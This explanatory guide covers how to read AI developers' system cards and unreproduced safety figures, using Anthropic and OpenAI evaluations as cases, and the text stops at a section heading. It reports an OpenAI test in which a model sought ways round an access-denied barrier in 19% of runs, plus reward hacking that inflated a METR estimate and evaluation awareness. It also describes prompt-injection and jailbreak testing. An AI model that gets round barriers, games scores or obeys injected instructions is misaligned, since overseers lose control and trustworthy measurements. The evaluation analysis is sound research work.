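# How to read AI developers' own safety evaluations when no one else has reproduced them

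## What a system card is and who produces its figures

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested its safety, and what safeguards the developer has added (filters, monitors and refusals meant to prevent harmful use). Journalists, officials and customers quote figures from these cards, often as facts about the model. Most of the figures come from tests that the developer ran and scored itself, and for many of them, nobody outside the company has the software or questions needed to repeat the test.

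### From model cards to system cards

The system card descends from a shorter document, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). People usually cite the paper as Mitchell et al., 2019, using the year of the conference where it appeared. Mitchell and her colleagues complained that users had no way to understand a trained model's systematic effects before deploying it. They wanted a standard record that would let buyers, policymakers and engineers compare models, including on whether they worked worse for some groups of people than for others.

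The cards were meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). The two worked examples were for a model that detects smiles in photographs and a model that detects toxic comments. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the template's nine sections: model details, intended use, evaluation factors, metrics, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations. None of these is for safety tests. A smile detector had little need for such a section, but *EvalCards* (2025) counts its absence as a gap in the template.

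System cards expanded the description from a language model alone to the system built around it. A model behaves differently once a company gives it standing instructions (a system prompt), tools and filters, and a card for the model alone can miss all of that. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from The AI Research Center, gives the example of OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, which described a product in which a router passed requests to one of several models. The essay also warns that the label "system card" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic uses it for documents about a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. In either usage, the developer normally writes the card about its own product.

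By 2026, these documents had grown from a page or two to the length of a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is over 200 pages long. It gives results in seven areas: the catastrophic risks named in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, such as help with biological weapons; cyberattack skills; responses to harmful requests; safety when the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps; alignment, meaning roughly whether the model acts as its developer intends; the model's own welfare; and general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), health advice, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate parts for biological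 and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities.

System cards combine figures from different organizations. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house and hired outside testers for some others. It generally took scores for rivals' models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. Parts of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card likewise cover tests by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research (an evaluation group). Readers can't assume that one organization produced all the numbers in a card, or even in a single table.

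### One test, from prompt to percentage

Anthropic reported two figures for how often Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to plainly harmful requests, and each resulted from a series of choices. The rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the API, the interface that programmers use, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai, the company's consumer site.

Anthropic began by choosing which version of the model to test. Developers save many snapshots during training and also build "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety training. For this test, Anthropic used the final snapshot without the extra safeguards it applies in production, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring. Those safeguards are in place when a customer sends the same prompts through the API, so an outsider with ordinary access can't test the same system that Anthropic did.

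The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Here it was minimal. The model received no system prompt through the API and a near-final version of the site's system prompt on claude.ai. Harmful responses fell from 5.33% through the API to 0.47% on claude.ai, which Anthropic attributes to the safety instructions in that prompt. Tests of agents need a much more extensive harness, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, treats such a test as a measurement of the harness and model together. A harness that only the developer has is an internal harness, and without it outsiders can't rerun the test as the developer ran it.

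The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an earlier version of the test more fully. That version used tens of thousands of prompts per model, and Anthropic printed three of them, including a request for ransomware that could spread through a corporate network. An outsider can see that these three were blunt, but only Anthropic can tell how hard the rest were or whether they resemble what real users ask.

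A grader then decides whether each response was harmful. In 2025 the grader was automatic and judged responses policy by policy. Anthropic calls its grading of the 2026 test deliberately conservative. Consistent with this, many of the responses that counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but failed because they included procedural detail. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. A different grader could reasonably pass that answer, which would raise the score without any change in the model. Readers can't check the grading against the transcripts, as Anthropic can, because they have only a short description of one exchange.

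Developers combine thousands of verdicts into one percentage. Claude Opus 4's headline score in the 2025 card was 98.43%, exactly midway between 97.92% with standard thinking and 98.94% with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on, so its score doesn't average the two modes. The choice of summary matters more when a model attempts each task several times, because very different percentages can accurately describe the same runs. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials and passes three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The same agent succeeds at least once in three trials about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

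Finally, the developer chooses the words that describe its figures. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the model mishandled harmful requests "somewhat more often" than its recent predecessors. In the body of the card, the model scores almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5's 96.34%, so the failure rate rose from 3.66% to 5.33%, or by nearly half. Wording can also misstate what a figure measures. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models "refused" more than 98.43% of the requests, but the table counted harmless responses, which are not always refusals.

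Anyone can check the wording against the table. At the earlier steps, an outsider depends on the developer's description, so mistakes there tend to surface only when the developer finds them. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the original runs. HealthBench is public, so an outsider could at least have tried running it. Few readers could have caught the error that Anthropic corrected in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after release. The card listed the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, as coming at "max" effort, when it had come at "high". In September 2025, Anthropic also replaced wrong numbers for a coding test in the Claude Opus 4 card, about a month after printing the right ones in another document. The developers deserve credit for logging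 these errors, but the logs can include only errors that somebody noticed.

### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the figure is supposed to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. A footnote leaves out claims about how a model tends to behave, because OpenAI thinks it is still unsettled how outsiders should test them. System cards contain many claims of this kind, so these claims need a separate category.

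A capability claim is about what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best work. For example, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only show that testers did too little to draw it out, which is called weak elicitation.

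Safeguard claims are about resistance to attack. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning one that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks. The reliability of that finding depends on the quality of the search, and a more skilled or patient attacker might find such a jailbreak.

One OpenAI test of behaviour gave GPT-6 Astra simulated office work and placed a barrier in its way, such as an access-denied error. In 19% of runs, the model looked for a way round the barrier. Figures like this depend on the situations the tester invents and on evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested and may act differently as a result. OpenAI is careful about this in places. In another of its tests, Astra never attacked a planted decoy, but the company cautions that this result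 does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real-world settings.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. Such a comparison requires that the models were given the same test. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones because its policies, graders and datasets change, which is a good reason not to build a trend line from old cards.

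A figure can support more than one kind of claim, and people misquote figures by using them for a kind they don't support. Anthropic's 94.67% for Fable 5.1 describes how the model behaves with no system prompt and no production safeguards, and it can be compared with Opus 5's 96.34%. It would be wrong to write that "Fable 5.1's safeguards stop 94.67% of harmful requests", because many of those safeguards were off.

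### Who measured, and who checked

A first-party figure is one that the model's developer measured, and a third-party figure is one that somebody else measured. The distinction depends on who ran the test, not on who wrote it or published the result. OpenAI's decoy test used problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, but OpenAI adapted and ran it, so the result is first-party. When developers report records on "third-party benchmarks", readers can mistake first-party results like this one for third-party figures. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a third-party figure, even though OpenAI published it in its own card and describes the work as a collaboration.

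Outsiders can check a first-party figure in three ways. The first is reproduction, in which an outsider runs the same test with the same set-up and gets the same result within error. To reproduce the 94.67%, an outsider would need Anthropic's prompts, its grader and access to the model without its production safeguards.

In a replication, another party tests the same claim with its own test or set-up. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, used its own benchmark to test whether the model would help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. With the separate biological filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Such a test can support or undermine the claim that the model itself refuses this kind of request,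 but it can't settle whether a particular percentage in OpenAI's card is correct, because the prompts and scoring are different.

The third way is document review, in which an outsider judges the developer's evidence and reasoning without rerunning the tests. There are few other ways to check claims that rest on an argument rather than a test that can be rerun. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues from a series of numbered claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of that part of the report in October 2026.

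Different fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. Until 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, used "replicated" for a rerun with the original authors' materials and "reproduced" for an independent rebuild. It then swapped the two terms. This report follows the newer convention, in which reproduction means repeating the test and replication means testing the claim afresh. Older papers may use the terms the other way round.

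A figure that nobody has tried to reproduce is neither confirmed nor refuted, though readers tend to treat it as one or the other. The second decimal place and the margin of error don't settle whether it is right, because Anthropic computed the margin from its own runs, and a grader that made the same mistake in every run would not widen it. The company's commercial interest is not enough reason to dismiss the figure either. The 94.67% was the lowest of the five API scores in Anthropic's table, below all four of its earlier models, and a company inventing its results would presumably have chosen a higher number. A failed reproduction would be evidence against the figure, because somebody would have rerun the test and got a different answer. If nobody has tried, the lack of a reproduction is not evidence for or against it.

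## What to write down about a reported figure

Before judging or citing a figure from a system card, a reader should write down what the developer measured and how. These details are seldom in one place. For a single result in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, they are spread across the introduction, the start of a chapter, the text before a table and the table's caption.

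A record with twelve fields is enough for most figures. Readers fill it in from the card, copy the developer's own words where those are ambiguous, and write "blank" for anything they can't find. Guessing at a missing entry misleads the next person to use the record, who will take the guess for something the developer disclosed.

| Field | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A percentage can count attempts, tasks or conversations | Table caption and the text just above it |
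| Model version | Snapshots and variants of one model behave differently | "Model evaluations" in the introduction; row labels |
| Safeguards on or off | With them off, the figure describes the model; with them on, it describes something closer to the product | Column headings; start of the chapter |
| Harness | Prompts, memory and retries can decide whether a model finishes a task | Text introducing the test |
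| Tools | An agent with a browser can do more, and attackers have more ways to reach it | Text introducing the test |
| Test budget | More attempts usually mean more successes, for a model or for its attacker | Captions, chart axes, footnotes |
| Task set and size | A rate from 14 scenarios is much coarser than one from thousands of prompts | Text introducing the test |
| Scorer and its error rate | A grader's mistakes become part of the score | Notes on grading; the error rate is often missing |
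| Runs and uncertainty | A small difference may be chance | "±" figures, error bars, footnotes |
| Comparison baseline | A rate is high or low only in relation to another | Other rows of the same table |
| Who ran it | A developer may run an outsider's test, or publish an outsider's result | "External testing" in the introduction; text introducing the test |
| Who has checked it | An unchecked figure rests on the developer's word | Mostly outside the card, in evaluators' and reviewers' own reports |

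These locations are typical of Anthropic's 2026 cards, but other developers arrange theirs differently. It also helps to note the card's date and read its changelog. In the 16 days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected charts that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. It also withdrew its description of a grading change to BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, because the published scores came from runs without that change. Anyone who filled in the model or scorer field from the first edition would have copied a mistake.

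"Who ran it" needs checking for each test, even within one chapter. The June card has several tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan ran one of these tests. For two others, on coding and computer use, Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Anthropic developed the browser test internally. Anthropic also tested two versions of the model in this chapter, a helpful-only variant on influence campaigns and the finished model on prompt injection.

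### STREAM and the reports it was tried on

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more demanding reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and studies of whether a model helps people perform better.

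The criteria fall into six groups. For threat relevance, developers should explain which danger the test bears on, give an example question and response, and state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. For test construction, they should report the number and type of questions, where the grading criteria came from, and how the answers were graded. If people did the grading, developers should report how often they agreed; if a model did it, they should report whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other automatic graders. For elicitation, they should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the model's best performance.

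For performance, McCaslin and colleagues ask for summary statistics, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions. They also ask the developer to describe who took part in any human baseline and how it recruited them or, if there is no baseline, to explain why and offer another comparison. The last group of questions is about the developer's conclusions: what would prove them wrong, what the developer predicts for the near future, how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements. These questions cover more than a single figure, but they are worth adding if the developer used the figure to help justify a release.

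STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, as McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly. A developer could therefore score well with a poor test by describing it fully.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the checklist to three reports from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They also helped to write STREAM, and acknowledge that the scoring required some subjective judgement.

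STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic graders. Reed and colleagues count 23. They took the best score that any test in any report achieved on each criterion, and found 16 criteria at least partially satisfied, of which eight were fully satisfied. Individual tests did much worse, even when partial satisfaction counts:

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partially satisfied |
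|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer printed an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said concretely what would show its conclusions to be false. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of their time. The sample is also small, and its cards are now well over a year old, so we can't assume the counts hold for the much longer cards of 2026.

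One of their case studies shows how an incomplete record can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio's recommendation came out only after the o3 report. But a reader who copied down "59%" without the answer format would have had no reason to suspect that a harder version might show an improvement.

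In the Gemini case, Google DeepMind used earlier Gemini models as the baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison showed progress but gave little sense of how dangerous the model was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same six results. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder answer format on one test.

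### What OpenAI and the Canadian government would have evaluators disclose

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook ends with its own list, written for outside evaluators who test agents. Its six headings are the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The budget entry is more demanding than STREAM on the same subject. It includes turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost, and where possible the expected cost per success, since a low success rate may still be worrying if attempts are cheap.

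The validity checks are the most useful addition to an ordinary record. They cover ways a score can be wrong even though the grader worked as designed, such as contamination, refusals and reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut). In an evaluation of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI cites, METR first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking.

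*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal industry department (ISED), applies to developers as well as outside evaluators. It is part of a series by an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing. It recommends disclosing the purpose of a test, its methods, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and explaining how far humans audited an automatic grader. None of the three documents recommends reporting the grader's error rate, and this explanation is as close as any of them comes.

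OpenAI's list doesn't mention confidence intervals or conflicts of interest. Leaving out conflicts of interest is odd in a document for third-party evaluators, who often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for payment. ISED has much less on budgets and reward hacking, so its list suits question sets better than long agent tasks. STREAM is the easiest to apply consistently because it comes with a scoring rubric, but it covers the narrowest field.

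The three also differ on what evaluators may leave out. OpenAI makes its list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which could cover trade secrets. ISED names three things to withhold, none for commercial reasons: dangerous data, insights that would help attackers, and test sets that might leak into training data. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit sensitive details, but ask them to show those details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report.

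None of the three lists has an entry for who has checked the result. *EvalCards* includes one, with space for the outside assessor's name, findings and a link, but it is marked "N.A" in the sample cards for the open models OLMo 2 and Qwen3. Developers usually publish a card on release day, before most outsiders have been able to test the model, so the reader has to fill in this field later.

### A worked record: prompt injection in the browser

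Anthropic's browser test measures how often hidden instructions take control of an agent using the web. The figure recorded here is the 6.5% attack success rate against Mythos 5 with the safeguards Anthropic had deployed in June 2026.

| Field | What Anthropic disclosed | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, and at least once in 25 of 129 scenarios | Whether "attempts" includes injections that the model never viewed |
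| Model version | Claude Mythos 5, final snapshot, with thinking on | Effort setting |
| Safeguards | On. With them off, the rate was 29.7%; with an updated set not yet deployed, 0% | What the safeguards are; how often they interrupt harmless tasks |
| Harness | Internal, built to represent products such as the Claude in Chrome extension | System prompt, memory, retries |
| Tools | A browser, read through screenshots or page text | Full list of tools and permissions |
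| Test budget | Ten attack attempts per scenario | The agent's limit on steps, tokens or time; whether the ten attacks differed |
| Task set and size | 129 environments never seen in training | An example attack; the mix of sites and harms |
| Scorer and its error rate | A program in the environment verified each success | Error rate |
| Runs and uncertainty | Up to 1,290 attempts | Number counted; margin of error |
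| Comparison baseline | With equivalent safeguards and thinking on: Mythos Preview 2.0%, Opus 4.8 0.5%, Sonnet 4.6 24.7% | Any other developer's model |
| Who ran it | Anthropic, with attacks by professional red-teamers | Whether the red-teamers were employees |
| Who has checked it | Anthropic mentions no outside check of this test | Any reproduction or replication |

The first blank is there because Anthropic defines the rate in two ways. In the text, it is successful injections as a share of those the model viewed, since an agent that never opens the poisoned page can't fall for it, but in the caption it is successful injections as a share of all attempts. Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290, and the non-zero rates in the column for updated safeguards (0.08%, 0.39% and 1.16%) match one, five and fifteen successes out of 1,290. So either Anthropic divided by all attempts, or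 the models in those rows viewed nearly every injection. This doesn't show which denominator Anthropic used for Mythos 5's 6.5%.

The unit of measurement changes the impression considerably. Attacks succeeded in about one attempt in fifteen, but at least once in 19% of scenarios. The per-scenario figure is more relevant when an attacker can try ten times. Anthropic describes its set-up as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker would know less about the target and would risk detection with each new attempt.

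The model field should name Mythos 5, even though most customers used Fable 5. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 because Fable 5's additional filters might have blocked or rerouted requests before they reached the model. It argues that the results also apply to Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. That is a reasonable inference, but the 6.5% is still a measurement of Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that independent evaluators couldn't repeat the measurement because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

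In the browser test, with equivalent safeguards, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. The executive summary omits this and describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its predecessors on malicious attacks, citing the coding and computer-use tests and a record result on Gray Swan's benchmark. Next to the browser table, Anthropic says plainly that the new model is behind the older two. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a document review from Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticises the card for reporting its safety regressions, including weaker defences against prompt injection, quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The browser result supports this criticism and is a good reason to take the exact claim from the table rather than the summary.

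The record also needs the figure's date, because both the test and the models change. Anthropic updates the attacks as models become resistant to them. An earlier version of the test gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate can't be compared with the 6.5%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic later reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions of Fable and Mythos in November, so the 6.5% applies to a superseded model.

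### How to treat a blank

A blank may mean that the developer forgot to report a detail, kept it as a trade secret or withheld it because publishing it would be dangerous. The missing number of attempts behind the 6.5% looks like an oversight, because Anthropic gave sample sizes for the earlier browser test (roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result). The system prompt and the design of the safeguards could be commercially sensitive, and they could also help attackers. Publishing the text of the attacks would be an obvious hazard. The reader usually can't be sure of the reason, and a blank alone is not evidence that the developer is hiding a bad result.

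Whatever the reason a detail is missing, its absence limits what readers can conclude. Without the attacks, the 0% for updated safeguards means only that they stopped this set of attacks, and no one outside can tell how they would do against others. Without a count of interrupted harmless tasks, readers can't tell how much the improvement disrupted ordinary use, since a filter that blocked every web page would also score 0%. Without a margin of error, readers can't safely rank models whose rates are close. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 6.5% and 0.5%, but it could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5's 29.7% and Opus 4.8's 31.5%, both without safeguards.

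Counting blanks is a poor way to compare developers, because a developer that publishes no test leaves no record to fill in. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what the large companies disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic published tests for four uses of its model (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), OpenAI published a single score for one use, and Google published none for Gemini. The record of Anthropic's browser test has many blanks partly because Anthropic published the test. Readers have even less information about Gemini's resistance to prompt injection.

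Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A realistic test of help with biological weapons may contain correct answers to questions about making them, and a full account of successful jailbreaks would show attackers how to repeat them. Publishing even harmless questions can spoil a test, because they may end up in the training data of later models. ISED accepts these reasons and suggests keeping a large part of any test set private. It also suggests that evaluators release different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer, which needs to know about the weaknesses to fix them.

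This case doesn't justify saying nothing about the rest of the test. ISED recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps print invented examples. Similarly, Reed and colleagues say that one example, redacted if necessary, would have helped readers of the Claude Opus 4 report tell whether a private set of 33 bioweapons questions required recalling facts or planning. In their scoring, a detail withheld as sensitive still counted as disclosed if a third party had attested to it. Such an attestation helps only partly, because readers learn that someone independent has seen the material but still can't examine it themselves.

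Developers can also mark what they have removed. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with redactions and a section on their scope, so readers at least know that something is missing. Many of the details missing from the browser record would need no redaction. Anthropic could publish the number of attempts, the margin of error and the checker's error rate without revealing a working injection, and these figures would be of little use to an attacker.

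## How the test set-up changes the result

The record of Anthropic's browser test left the system prompt, memory and retries blank. Details like these can move a model's score by tens of percentage points. The best measurements of their effect come from public tests, because anyone with access to a model can run these tests under several set-ups, while only the developer can do that with an internal harness.

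### Harness and context handling

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 problems in which a model has to fix real software bugs. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, the difference was up to 15 points. Epoch writes these figures as "11%" and "15%", but The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives them as percentage points and describes a chart with scores from roughly 55% to 72%.

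The set-up matters much less when a model only has to answer questions. Epoch tested one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, using several prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences could have been due to chance.

A developer can also keep adjusting a harness until it suits one test. *Best Practice*, from the government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest. Readers can't rule this mistake out unless the system card describes how the developer tuned its harness.

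For open models, the score also depends on which company hosts the model. The Decoder reports that the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Some hosts cut responses short or rejected requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. A low score from an outside evaluator may therefore reflect a bad host. The network advises comparing early results with the developer's scores and investigating large gaps. That is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score is low will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

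On long tasks, the history can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the harness must also select what to keep. One solution is compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It shows the gain in a chart but gives no figures for it in the text.

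OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives figures for a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce). OpenAI produced these figures itself and has an interest in the higher score, but the games are public and both settings are available to its customers, so outsiders can repeat the experiment.

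### Test budget

A small token budget can stop a model before it finishes a task. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI doesn't specify whether 59% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. On The Last Ones, an AISI range with 32 steps, a model that completed 10 steps would reach about 16 after a relative rise of 59%, but about 29 after a rise of 59 points. Quoting the figure as "up to 59%" is therefore safer than converting it into points.

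In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the same harness and compared scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at a larger one. They report the gains in points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
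| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, health advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is a rough estimate. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

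The effect of a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the same two benchmarks that gained 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table. The results are compatible because the table starts from budgets that were already large. A reader who saw only one of them would misjudge how much budget matters in software engineering.

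Token limits lower scores most on long tasks, where models are most likely to run out. AISI estimates the longest cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate is roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. The limit also affects estimates of progress, since the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger limit.

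Evaluators also choose how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 25.2 points over their first answers when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The larger gain is a fair measure of how much repeated attempts help someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. A student who can't tell which of ten answers is correct would benefit much less.

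### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. OpenAI had tried the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

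| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but that explains very little of the gap, since at max effort the scores are still 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. Effort changed the score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Adapter, so a reader can't estimate the effect of one setting without knowing the others.

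Both scores are legitimate, and ARC Prize now reports both on its leaderboard. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Adapter tests what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to how customers use the model.

The main problem was the comparison with other models. The results table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own API harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but not that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that those two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so it had good reason to expect the mixed comparison to exaggerate the improvement.

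The mixed comparison spread widely, and TNW admits repeating it without mentioning the harnesses. TNW gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase, so Astra was a very large advance on this test under either harness. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, so 30.2% was far below that model's limit.

Outsiders could discover all this because ARC Prize runs the benchmark and the Adapter relies on API features that any developer can use. If ARC-AGI-3 had been an internal OpenAI test, readers would have had a single score and could not have known whether a different harness would lower it by 37 points.

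### The edits to OpenAI's launch post

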